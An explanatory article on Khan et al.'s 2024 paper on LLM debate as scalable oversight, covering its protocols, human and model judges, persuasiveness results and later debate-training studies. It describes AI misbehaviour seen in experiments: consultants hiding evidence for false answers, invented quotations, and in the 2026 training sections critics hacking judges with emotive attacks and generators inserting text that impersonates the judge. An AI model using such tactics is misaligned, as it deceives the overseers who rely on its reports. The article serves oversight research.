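# Khan et al. 2024, "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers"

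## What the paper asked and how the debates were run

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, tests debate as a way to check the answers of AI systems. Two large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one. The debaters had read the story that the question was about, but the judge had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. LLM judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

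Khan and colleagues, ten authors from University College London, Anthropic and several smaller organisations, posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 9 February 2024. They presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna, as the first talk in the *Oral 1A Alignment* session. It won one of the ten Best Paper awards listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024).

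### Supervising a model that knows more

Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a very common method, people rate or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether a weaker judge can tell if a stronger model is right when nobody has the correct answers to check against.

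One proposed method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, described in 2018 in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two copies of a strong model argue before a judge, and training rewards the copy that wins. A debater that makes a false claim gives its opponent a chance to expose it, so honesty should be the better strategy if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

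Language models were too weak for a real test at the time, so the three ran a toy version with images, described in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Two models saw the same picture of a 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model acting as judge. After six rounds, the judge named the right digit 89% of the time, compared with about 59% when the pixels were random.

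The 2018 proposal also limited how much the judge had to check. Debate grew out of Christiano's search for ways to break hard questions into easier ones. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one sub-claim, and the judge checks only that. Khan and colleagues left this out, so their judge reads the whole transcript and weighs everything in it. That makes the experiment much easier to run, but it gives up the feature that would let a judge with limited time oversee an argument too long to read. A good result is therefore evidence that hearing two opposed sides helps, but only indirect evidence for the 2018 protocol.

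### Earlier experiments on the same stories

In the first experiments with people, debate did not help them answer questions. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates between human debaters on questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Khan and colleagues later used. They reported the result for one-turn debates in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, and a second paper reported the same for two turns.

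Michael and colleagues, at New York University, did find a gain in 2023. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. The debaters read a QuALITY story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short certified quotes. A judge could end the debate after any round, and earned the score

log₂ p − 0.05 t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge had asked for another round. The logarithm makes it pay to report honest probabilities. The second term puts a price on time: for a judge who stands at 80% on the right answer, one more round breaks even only if it lifts that figure to about 83%.

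Michael and colleagues also devised consultancy, the comparison that Khan and colleagues kept. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with one human facing one expert who may be lying. Their judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at argument or deception for the protocol to matter, or that they had not worked hard enough on its prompt. Their error analysis fits the first explanation. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the mistakes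 in human consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often. Debate should therefore work better as skill rises, and consultancy worse. Testing this requires debaters at many skill levels, which are easier to get from language models than from a university debate team.

### The questions

QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!) is a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, each with four options. The question writers read each text in full. Other workers then tried to answer the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Khan and colleagues used only the science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and their median length is about 7,000 tokens (a token is a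 word or a piece of one). Few judges were likely to have read the stories, and real-world knowledge is little help in answering questions about fictional worlds.

A question had to pass five filters:

- every untimed reader had answered it correctly;
- fewer than half of the 45-second readers had answered it correctly;
- every untimed reader had called it answerable and unambiguous;
- the untimed readers' average rating of how much context it required was at least 1.5;
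- the question writer's own answer matched the one that the readers agreed on.

This leaves questions that people can't answer by skimming the story but that have a clear answer for anyone who reads it. Such questions favor debate, since the side with the right answer should usually be able to find support in the text.

The authors kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had picked as the best distractor. A tempting wrong answer gives the debater defending it something to quote. It also made the models less likely to concede, which they often did when they had to defend a false answer. A concession reveals the correct answer to the judge and makes the protocol look better than it is. The authors chose to hide the stories from the judge after debate had failed to help in trials where the judge and debaters saw the same material.

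### The protocols

In static debate, two copies of one model each receive the full story, the question and an answer to defend. Their prompts are otherwise the same, because in real use nobody would know which debater was defending the wrong answer. In each of three rounds, both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. They are told to open with their own case, then attack the opponent's case, then give a rebuttal. Each model plans in a private scratchpad before it writes. The judge reads the finished transcript and chooses an answer.

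Interactive debate differs only in that the judge may comment or put questions between rounds, and both debaters see what the judge writes.

Consultancy also runs for three rounds, with one model defending an assigned answer and a judge questioning it. Accuracy in consultancy is an average of two cases:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

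A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%. The human study also included a static form of consultancy, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person read the transcript afterwards.

A debater could use up to 150 words per argument and a consultant up to 300, which limited both protocols to 900 words of argument in total. The cap was needed because model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Khan et al. asked debaters for about 100 words, drew several drafts and discarded those under 70 or over 150.

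The prompts for consultants and interactive debaters included a reminder that winning came ahead of absolute honesty, but the prompt for static debate did not. This may have affected the comparison, but the direction is hard to guess because consultants with the right answer got the reminder too.

Because the judge cannot see the story, a debater could invent quotations. To guard against this, debaters mark their quotations, and a simple program searches the story for each one, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The program labels exact matches "verified" and all other marked quotations "unverified", and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Under early prompts, model judges believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones, and it took more explicit instructions to change that. The program checks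 only that the words occur in the story, not who speaks them, when they are spoken, or what the next sentence adds.

The debaters and consultants came from a pool of five 2023 models: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. All except Claude 1.3 also served as judges. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts of each argument, and a second model call chose the most convincing one. Model judges favoured answer A over B regardless of the arguments, so they judged every static debate twice, the second time with the two sides swapped. Two other judges served as reference points: a naive judge, who saw only the question and the two answers, and an expert judge, who could read the whole story.

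### The human judges

Khan et al. hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, an annotation platform that recruits by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In a training week, each worker judged 24 questions and saw the right answer after each one. These questions came from an easier set about articles in *Slate* magazine, so the workers didn't learn from answers to the hard science-fiction questions. In a second week, the workers judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers, and Khan et al. used this round to select the judges.

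Khan et al. selected the judges without using their accuracy scores, because the paper studies supervision without an answer key. They dropped the quarter of workers whose answers agreed least with the group's, along with anyone whose written explanations they had rated low, which left twenty-one judges. When they checked the accuracy scores afterwards, the workers ranked in much the same order as they had by agreement.

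Seven smaller experiments in November and December 2023 were used to refine the prompts and the debaters. The main test began on 20 December with 47 new questions, and produced 953 judgements across the static and interactive forms of debate and consultancy. No judge was asked about the same story twice. The models argued each case anew for every judge, so judges with the same question and protocol read different transcripts. Judges gave a probability between 5% and 95%, in steps of five with 50% excluded, and explained their choice in writing. They were not told whether they were right.

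In consultancy, the consultant was randomly assigned the right or wrong answer, independently for each transcript. If each judge had instead seen an exact half-and-half split, a judge who had just agreed with several consultants in a row could have inferred that the next ones were probably wrong.

The 953 judgements come from 47 questions and 21 people. Repeated judgements on the same question are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 953. The naive human judges, who read no arguments, answered a different set of 24 questions in January 2024. Part of the difference between their results and those of the debate judges could therefore come from differences in question difficulty.

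### One question from start to finish

In one static debate from the human study, the question is who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of another character, Eddie, and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and enjoy lunch together. In the wrong answer, Eddie uses the hike to teach her all about isotopes.

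Debater A, who argues for the correct answer, first cites Eddie's insistence that there must be uranium nearby, the pair's decision to give up after searching for most of the morning, and the suggestion that they eat their sandwiches. Debater B quotes Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile and presents it as conversation from the hike.

In the second round, A disputes only the passage's place in the story. The explanation comes from a dinner conversation after the hike, and A quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B replies that the hike was a lesson as well as a search and quotes more of Eddie's explanation, this time about heat and chain reactions.

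A's last argument is that the mother's presence shows the whole conversation took place indoors. B then changes its argument, saying that the timing matters less than Teena's learning throughout the story. This concedes the disputed point, because B's incorrect answer says the lesson took place on the hike. The judge chose A with 85% confidence, noting that the isotope conversation seemed to have happened at dinner. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could have shown the judge the same passage about the atomic pile, with no opponent to quote the mother.

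Debate did not always go this well. Another question was about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, two visitors to Earth tell each other why they came. One is researching humanoid flesh as a delicacy, and the other is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Each debater quoted one of these lines and attributed it to Paul. Both lines are in the story, so the quote tool could not show which debater was right. The next line of the story would have shown that Paul is the one interested in meat, because in it he frowns and complains that such tourism could spoil a lot of good meat. The debater with the right answer never quoted that line and repeated the same quotation in all three rounds. The judge picked the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

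## The authors' first claim: debate makes non-expert judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues state their first finding as "Weak judges can supervise strong debaters", where a weak judge is one who hasn't read the story. They claim that such a judge answers more accurately after a debate than after questioning a single consultant or with no help. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose the right answer.

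| Judge | Naive (no arguments) | Consultancy | Debate | Expert (full story) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The naive scores are near 50% because there are two answers and a judge without the story can do little but guess. A model that had memorised the stories in training would have scored well above that, so the 48% suggests that the model hadn't. People scored 60%, perhaps because the wording sometimes hinted at the correct answer. They also answered a different set of questions.

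Debate added 28 points for people and 28 for models. To put a gain like this in proportion, Khan et al. divide it by the largest gain available, which is the distance between the naive judge and the expert judge:

share of the gap closed = (protocol − naive) / (expert − naive)

By this measure, debate closes (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%, of the gap for model judges, and consultancy closes about 13%. The model scores in the table come from the same 47 questions as the human study, so they could easily be off by several points. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed 60% of the gap, which suggests that the 63% was not due to chance. With stronger judge models, debate closed more of the gap and consultancy closed less.

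How much of the accuracy gap debate closes for human judges depends on the ceiling we assume. Readers with the full text score 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, and Khan et al. treat that as a lower bound on the ceiling because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Debate closes nearly the whole gap if the ceiling is 89%, but 70% of it if the ceiling is 100%.

### How solid the human result is

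Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static form (p = 0.001) and the interactive form (p = 0.048). The second p-value is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the evidence is weaker still if the test treated repeated judgements on one question as independent.

The earlier rounds of the human study are better evidence than the second p-value. They used different questions, and the prompts, debater models and word limits changed between rounds. Judges' accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate had the higher accuracy in every experiment that included both protocols. These were trial runs for refining the set-up, so they aren't independent replications, but a result that depended on one particular prompt would probably have disappeared when the prompts changed.

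When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the expert, their judges scored 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. Khan et al.'s judges scored 88% in debates and 78% in consultancies. The consultancy scores were similar, so debate's advantage in Khan et al. came almost entirely from higher debate scores. The two studies had different judges and questions, so this is only a rough comparison.

Human judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask the debaters questions. This surprised the authors, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear. When a model asked the questions and a model judged, accuracy was slightly lower than in static debates. Questions may not help because the opposing debater already raises most of the objections a judge would think of. The result is good news for using debate at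 scale, because a static debate needs a person only at the end.

### Why the second debater helps

The human judges got 161 of their 953 answers wrong, with an error rate of 22% in consultancies and 12% in debates. Khan et al. read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story for each mistake, then labelled the mistake with one or more causes.

In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgements, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. One question was why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted one townsperson after another who had never heard of him. When the judge asked whether Gorka might be a visitor from space, the consultant conceded that this was possible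 and went back to quoting the townspeople. It never quoted a line that would have settled the question, in which a character mentions visiting every habitable star system from a home near Canopus. The judge chose the false-name answer with 55% confidence.

A judge's questions can expose a weak argument. Another consultant had to argue that a man named Conners was angry because a senator had reprimanded him. The judge asked for the passage with the senator in it, but the consultant could only offer one with the senator's secretary. When pressed again, it conceded that it had inferred the reprimand. The judge picked the other answer with 85% confidence.

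The two cases differ in what the judge needed to find. A judge can ask for evidence that the consultant's answer requires, and notice when none comes. Evidence for the *other* answer is much harder to get, because the judge doesn't know that it exists and the consultant has no reason to offer it. The judge may then be unable to tell an honest consultant from one that is hiding something. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and is arguing for the other answer, so it has good reason to produce the missing quote.

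When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes poorly, which happened in 67% of these cases. In 26%, that debater had not answered the other side properly. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 25%, the judge misread the debate or overlooked evidence. Some cases had more than one of these problems. The authors conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did, which is why they expected better debaters to help. However, they labelled the errors with hindsight, and it is easier to spot the quote a debater should have used when you already know the answer.

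The judges' feedback fits this account. Of the 16 who filled in a form partway through the study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, and 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Accuracy also varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy, where it depended a lot on how well the judge coped with a consultant who was wrong.

### Confidence and pooled judgements

A supervisor who will sometimes be wrong benefits from knowing which answers to trust. In static debate, judges were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. Since overall accuracy was about 88%, the remaining answers must have been right about 77% of the time. The judges had given these answers confidences of 70% or less, so they were underconfident. Debate also beat consultancy at every confidence cut-off.

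The usual measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average of

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The judges had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy. They had also spent an hour or two on a calibration training game beforehand, after an earlier scoring system had left many of them believing that maximum confidence was always the best policy.

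Other judges may be less well calibrated. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of GPT-4o. Debate again led to higher accuracy than consultancy (70.1% against 60.0%) and a better Brier score (0.231 against 0.335). But these judges were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Their Brier score with debate was only slightly better than they would have got by answering 50% every time, and their score with consultancy was worse.

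Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about little-known technologies, with no hidden text. Keeping only the judgements with at least 75% confidence raised human accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A cut-off of 85% raised it by just one more point and kept only 27.6% of the judgements. So confidence after a debate does help predict accuracy in other settings, but the 94% that Khan et al. report seems specific to their trained judges and to stories that debaters could quote.

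Khan et al. also pooled several people's answers to the same question by adding up their confidence in each answer and choosing the one with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If six judges are each right 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote with ties broken at random is right about 98.6% of the time. The pooled judges came close to that, so they can't have made many of the same mistakes. But each judge had read a separately generated debate, so pooling may have made up for weak debates as well as careless judging. The authors leave open which mattered more. This matters in practice because six people reading the same debate might do less well than six people each reading a different one.

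Pooling votes helped less when the judge was a model. Pooling three votes by GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcript cut its errors in debate by 19%, which implies that its accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%. Three equally accurate but independent voters would have reached about 89%, so the model often repeated its mistakes. In consultancy, extra votes lowered its accuracy very slightly.

Carro and colleagues found a similar difference between people and models. Confidence-weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people to 65.3% after a debate, the best result of any protocol they tried with human judges. Voting by three or seven copies of a model produced no significant gain.

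### Where model judges fall short

People outscored the model judges in every protocol. The model judges' biases toward longer arguments and one answer position help explain the gap, as does their tendency to trust unverified quotes. Debaters' ratings rose when they wrote 200 or 300 words instead of 100. Position swayed GPT-3.5-Turbo most, but GPT-4-Turbo also sometimes reversed its verdict when the two sides swapped places, with more than 98% confidence both times. GPT-4-Turbo was generally overconfident on the same transcripts that left people underconfident.

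The word limits and the swapped second judgement limit how much these biases distort the comparison between protocols, but they don't make the judge better at weighing evidence. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few judged debates with the correct answers did raise its accuracy, by about six points. This requires examples with known answers, and in the situation the paper is about, those would have to come from easier questions.

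*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from current model judges, but that all five 2026 models it tested still had a length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports very little length bias in 21 model judges, but it used a single benchmark and one measure of that bias, and it cautions against generalising. Anyone repeating the experiment today could probably worry less about which answer comes first, but should keep the word limits.

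Khan et al. ran debates of up to six rounds, and the model judges' accuracy peaked after one or two. With further rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held roughly steady, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly. Accuracy in consultancy improved with more rounds, possibly because a judge that keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant.

The authors suspect that the debater with the wrong answer grows more persuasive as a debate goes on, but their data are mixed. The model that selected the arguments rated the wrong side as less convincing in later rounds, although it compared each draft with a one-line placeholder instead of the opponent's real reply. The authors chose three rounds to leave room for a case, an attack and a rebuttal. They did not vary the number of rounds for human judges, and 44% of those who gave feedback thought more than three would be useful.

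Khan et al. found that extra rounds hurt their weakest judge most, but a later experiment found that extra turns helped a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with feedback from an AI judge and compared three formats: an answer alone, an answer with a critique, and an answer with a critique and a rebuttal. When the judge was deliberately weakened, each added turn kept its verdicts more reliable during training and led to more accurate answers. Adding the rebuttal nearly made up for the weakening. The two results may be compatible if the kind of weakness matters, since a judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow an argument about it, which GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge in Khan et al., often could not do. The later debaters were also trained on the task, while Khan et al. only prompted theirs and filtered their outputs.

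### A small replication

Anthony Fleming reran the model experiment as a project for an AI safety course, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*. It took about four hours and $60. GPT-4 Turbo played every role on 40 questions, and the judge read each debater's first draft, with no selection for persuasiveness.

The judge scored 40% with no help, 82.5% after a debate, 75% after an interactive debate and 85% with the full story. With a consultant, it scored 97.5% when the consultant was right and 32.5% when the consultant was wrong, an average of 65%. Fleming's post gives 57.5%, apparently because of an error in adding up the two rows. The judge sided with its consultant in 66 of 80 cases.

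Fleming's replication supports the ranking of the protocols and shows that debate can help without the compute-intensive selection step. It can't support much finer distinctions, because the standard error on the debate score is about six points and the difference between static and interactive debate is three questions. Fleming also used Khan et al.'s code and one of their models, so the replication would share any flaw in their design. Its debate score is higher than the 76% that Khan et al. got with optimised debaters, but only by about one standard error, which is too little to count against their claim that persuasiveness helps.

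## The authors' second claim: more persuasive debaters help the truth

Khan and colleagues' second claim is that "Optimising debaters for persuasiveness improves a judge's ability to identify truth in debates". They measure a debater's persuasiveness by how often it wins the judge's vote, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the claim holds, developers could train models to win debates about questions that nobody can check, and the judge's verdicts should become more accurate. The claim isn't obvious, because a more persuasive model is also better at defending wrong answers.

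### Measuring persuasiveness

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so two debaters argue every question twice and swap answers in between. The win rate is the average of the two:

win rate = ½ × (share of votes before the swap + share of votes after it)

A debater that gets 70% of the votes before the swap and 50% after it has a win rate of 60%. A debater with a win rate above 50% counts as more persuasive than its opponent.

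To compare many debaters, the authors turn win rates into Elo ratings, the skill scores used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so the authors set plain Claude 2.1 at 0. Their best-known debater, GPT-4-Turbo choosing among sixteen drafts, has a rating of 141. Against a debater rated 0, its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%. The authors fitted all the ratings together, choosing the values that brought the predicted win rates closest to the observed ones.

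Khan et al. advise other researchers to tune debaters for rating rather than judge accuracy. Accuracy rises when the debater on the wrong side concedes, but conceding loses that debater votes and so lowers its rating.

### Two ways to strengthen an argument

Khan et al. made debaters more persuasive without training them. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, which works like this in each round:

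1. The debater writes N drafts of its argument, and the quote tool labels the quotations in them.
2. A program places each draft in the transcript opposite a dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
3. A preference model, which hasn't read the story, says which side is winning. The draft's score is the probability that the model gives to the debater's side.
4. The draft with the highest score goes into the debate.

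In one example, a debater argues that a story's narrator doesn't see a character called Gorb as a hero. Two drafts of the argument score 99.98% and 95%, both very high because the dummy opponent offers no argument. The method therefore picks the draft that scores highest unopposed, which may not be the one that holds up best against a real reply.

In the second method, critique-and-refinement, a critic model with access to the story writes several short critiques of a debater's draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft accordingly. This made debaters more persuasive than they were without help, but less persuasive than best-of-N did with the same number of model calls. It also led to more concessions, because some critiques called for the debater on the wrong side to provide evidence that didn't exist.

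### The tournament

The authors built 20 debaters from four models by varying the number of drafts and critiques. A full tournament would have needed 190 pairings, so they used a Swiss system, where each debater meets opponents of similar standing. Each debater played four matches over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

They then used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong one. Debaters did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

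The evidence for the claim is that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grows as debaters become more persuasive. When two copies of one model debate, they are equally skilled, so the judge's accuracy depends only on the size of this advantage. Under the Elo formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. If greater persuasiveness raised a model's ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect answers equally, accuracy would stay the same.

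The authors checked this on 400 other questions by having each debater argue against a copy of itself. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating, whether the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The base model had the largest effect on a debater's rating, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the others. This makes the link between persuasiveness and accuracy harder to interpret, because GPT-4-Turbo may also read stories better, which should help it find better evidence for the truth. But judge accuracy also rose when the authors kept the model fixed and increased the number of drafts, up to about sixteen, and reading ability can't explain that rise.

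Quotations probably explain part of why more persuasive debaters help the truth. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and made up quotes less often. Accuracy fell when the authors removed the quote tool, and rose well above the normal level when they let debaters use only quotes. A debater that wins by quoting the story is limited to what the story contains, which usually favours the right answer.

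### Why persuasive consultants mislead

In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The authors suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones. Picking the most convincing draft would then mainly strengthen arguments for false answers, where there is more room to improve and where the chosen draft can be deceptive.

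Part of the result follows from the arithmetic. Let p be how often the judge agrees with a consultant who is right, and q how often the judge agrees with one who is wrong. Then

win rate = ½ (p + q)

accuracy = ½ + ½ (p − q)

If p is already close to 1, a higher win rate has to come almost entirely from a higher q, which lowers accuracy. In Fleming's small replication, p was 97.5% and q was 67.5%, so a more persuasive consultant would almost certainly have lowered accuracy.

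Debate has no such constraint, because two copies of one model each win half the time on average, however skilled they are. The judge's accuracy can therefore rise or fall, which makes the debate trend the more informative of the two findings. The authors' explanation, that optimisation helps the right side more than the wrong side, mostly restates the result. Their error analysis suggests a better explanation. It traced most wrong verdicts in debates to poor quotes, and choosing among sixteen drafts gives the debater with the right answer more chances to include a good one.

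### Limits that the authors report

In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates. When the authors used GPT-4-Base to select the drafts instead, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge fell and the link between rating and accuracy weakened. They attribute this to the two models having different preferences, but GPT-4-Base also had a strong position bias, so it may have been a poor selector. Accuracy still rose with rating when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges, so the selector and judge don't have to be the same model, but using a model to pick arguments for human judges would probably lose some of the benefit.

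The evidence from human judges is weaker. In January 2024, the authors collected 519 human judgements of debates by two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen (rated −60). People were less accurate on these debates than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, as the claim predicts. But they were about equally accurate with both debaters, even though Claude should beat GPT-3.5 in 69% of their debates according to the ratings. The authors conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

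This comparison also changes the model along with the persuasiveness. One of the earlier human trials used GPT-4 without picking the best of sixteen drafts, and judges' accuracy in static debate was within a few points of that in the other trials. The trials used different questions, which could hide a small effect, but the results show no sign that this selection helped human judges. The evidence that selection itself helps judges find the truth therefore comes from model judges.

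### From selection to training

The 2018 proposal was to train models on debate, and training can optimize for winning much more strongly than selecting among drafts can. If a model writes a particular manipulative argument once in a thousand tries, that argument has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among sixteen drafts. Reinforcement learning repeatedly makes winning arguments more likely, so a manipulative argument that wins can become common even if it was rare at first.

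When the authors presented the paper online, one reader had expected "more persuasive" to mean training against the judge, and thought the result would generalise much less far without it. One author replied that best-of-N approximates reinforcement learning very well. Another called it a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of training, but said real training would allow far more optimisation. The second answer has held up better, because later training runs produced behaviour that nobody reported from the sixteen-draft debates.

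The first attempts to train debaters had modest results. Khan et al. trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to imitate human debaters, but it remained less persuasive than Claude 2.0. In a 2023 project at Anthropic, researchers trained debaters with reinforcement learning and found no significant gain in judge accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first such gain. They trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of outputs to teach a model to favour the better one. Like Khan et al., they used QuALITY questions with two answers and assigned the sides, so their study is the closest test of the second claim under training. Their result supports it.

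### A different game: generators and critics

In the 2024 debates, the researchers assigned the answers, so one debater always had to defend a false one. In the 2026 training experiments, a generator wrote its own solution to an open problem and a critic attacked it. The judge saw the same problem as the generator and critic, and decided whether the solution was correct.

The newer experiments also mainly measure success by whether the generator's solutions improve, while Khan et al. measured whether the judge became more accurate. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a harsh critic reduces the judge's support for correct solutions to 30% and for wrong ones to 10%. The judge now rejects nearly everything, but the generator still gets more reward for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

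Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, studied this game in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). They still used selection, but replaced the dummy reply with real critiques. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every pair of solution and critique. The researchers could then calculate which solution would do best if the critic always chose its strongest critique.

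On programming problems with no critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. A critic also helped with formal proofs. A rebuttal from the generator helped further on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on proofs. Selecting the most persuasive critiques added almost nothing to the benefit of an ordinary critique. However, the main comparison used only 28 problems and the estimates were noisy, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

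In one of the paper's examples, a persuasive critique led the judge to the correct verdict through a false calculation. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching tree, and the generator had guessed a formula. A weak critique included no case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the example of a tree with two branches of one step each, where the formula gives 6, and stated that the right answer was 4. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The formula is wrong, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

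Selection rewards such a critique if the judge believes it, and training can reward it thousands of times. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses another 2026 experiment, in which a team trained generators and critics on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then denounce it in the final message, when the generator could no longer reply.

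This is judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of being right. Carro and colleagues describe preventing it as an open challenge. The setting may have made it worse, because the debaters could already solve most of the problems and the researchers had restricted how much the debaters could reason.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a more favourable result on harder problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted "correct" six times, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic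 0.25. The same model learned both roles. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where they trained the model on them directly.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The gain is small, at about two points, and the paper's estimate that debate is almost certainly better overstates the evidence because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

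After accuracy peaked, training without a critic kept raising the judge's approval while accuracy fell. The generator had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and it did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks with no answer key, nobody could tell when to stop training, so preventing this decline matters more than the two-point difference.

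This result depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. The 2024 debates also had a word cap, but only to keep the comparison fair. Even with 150 words, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error.

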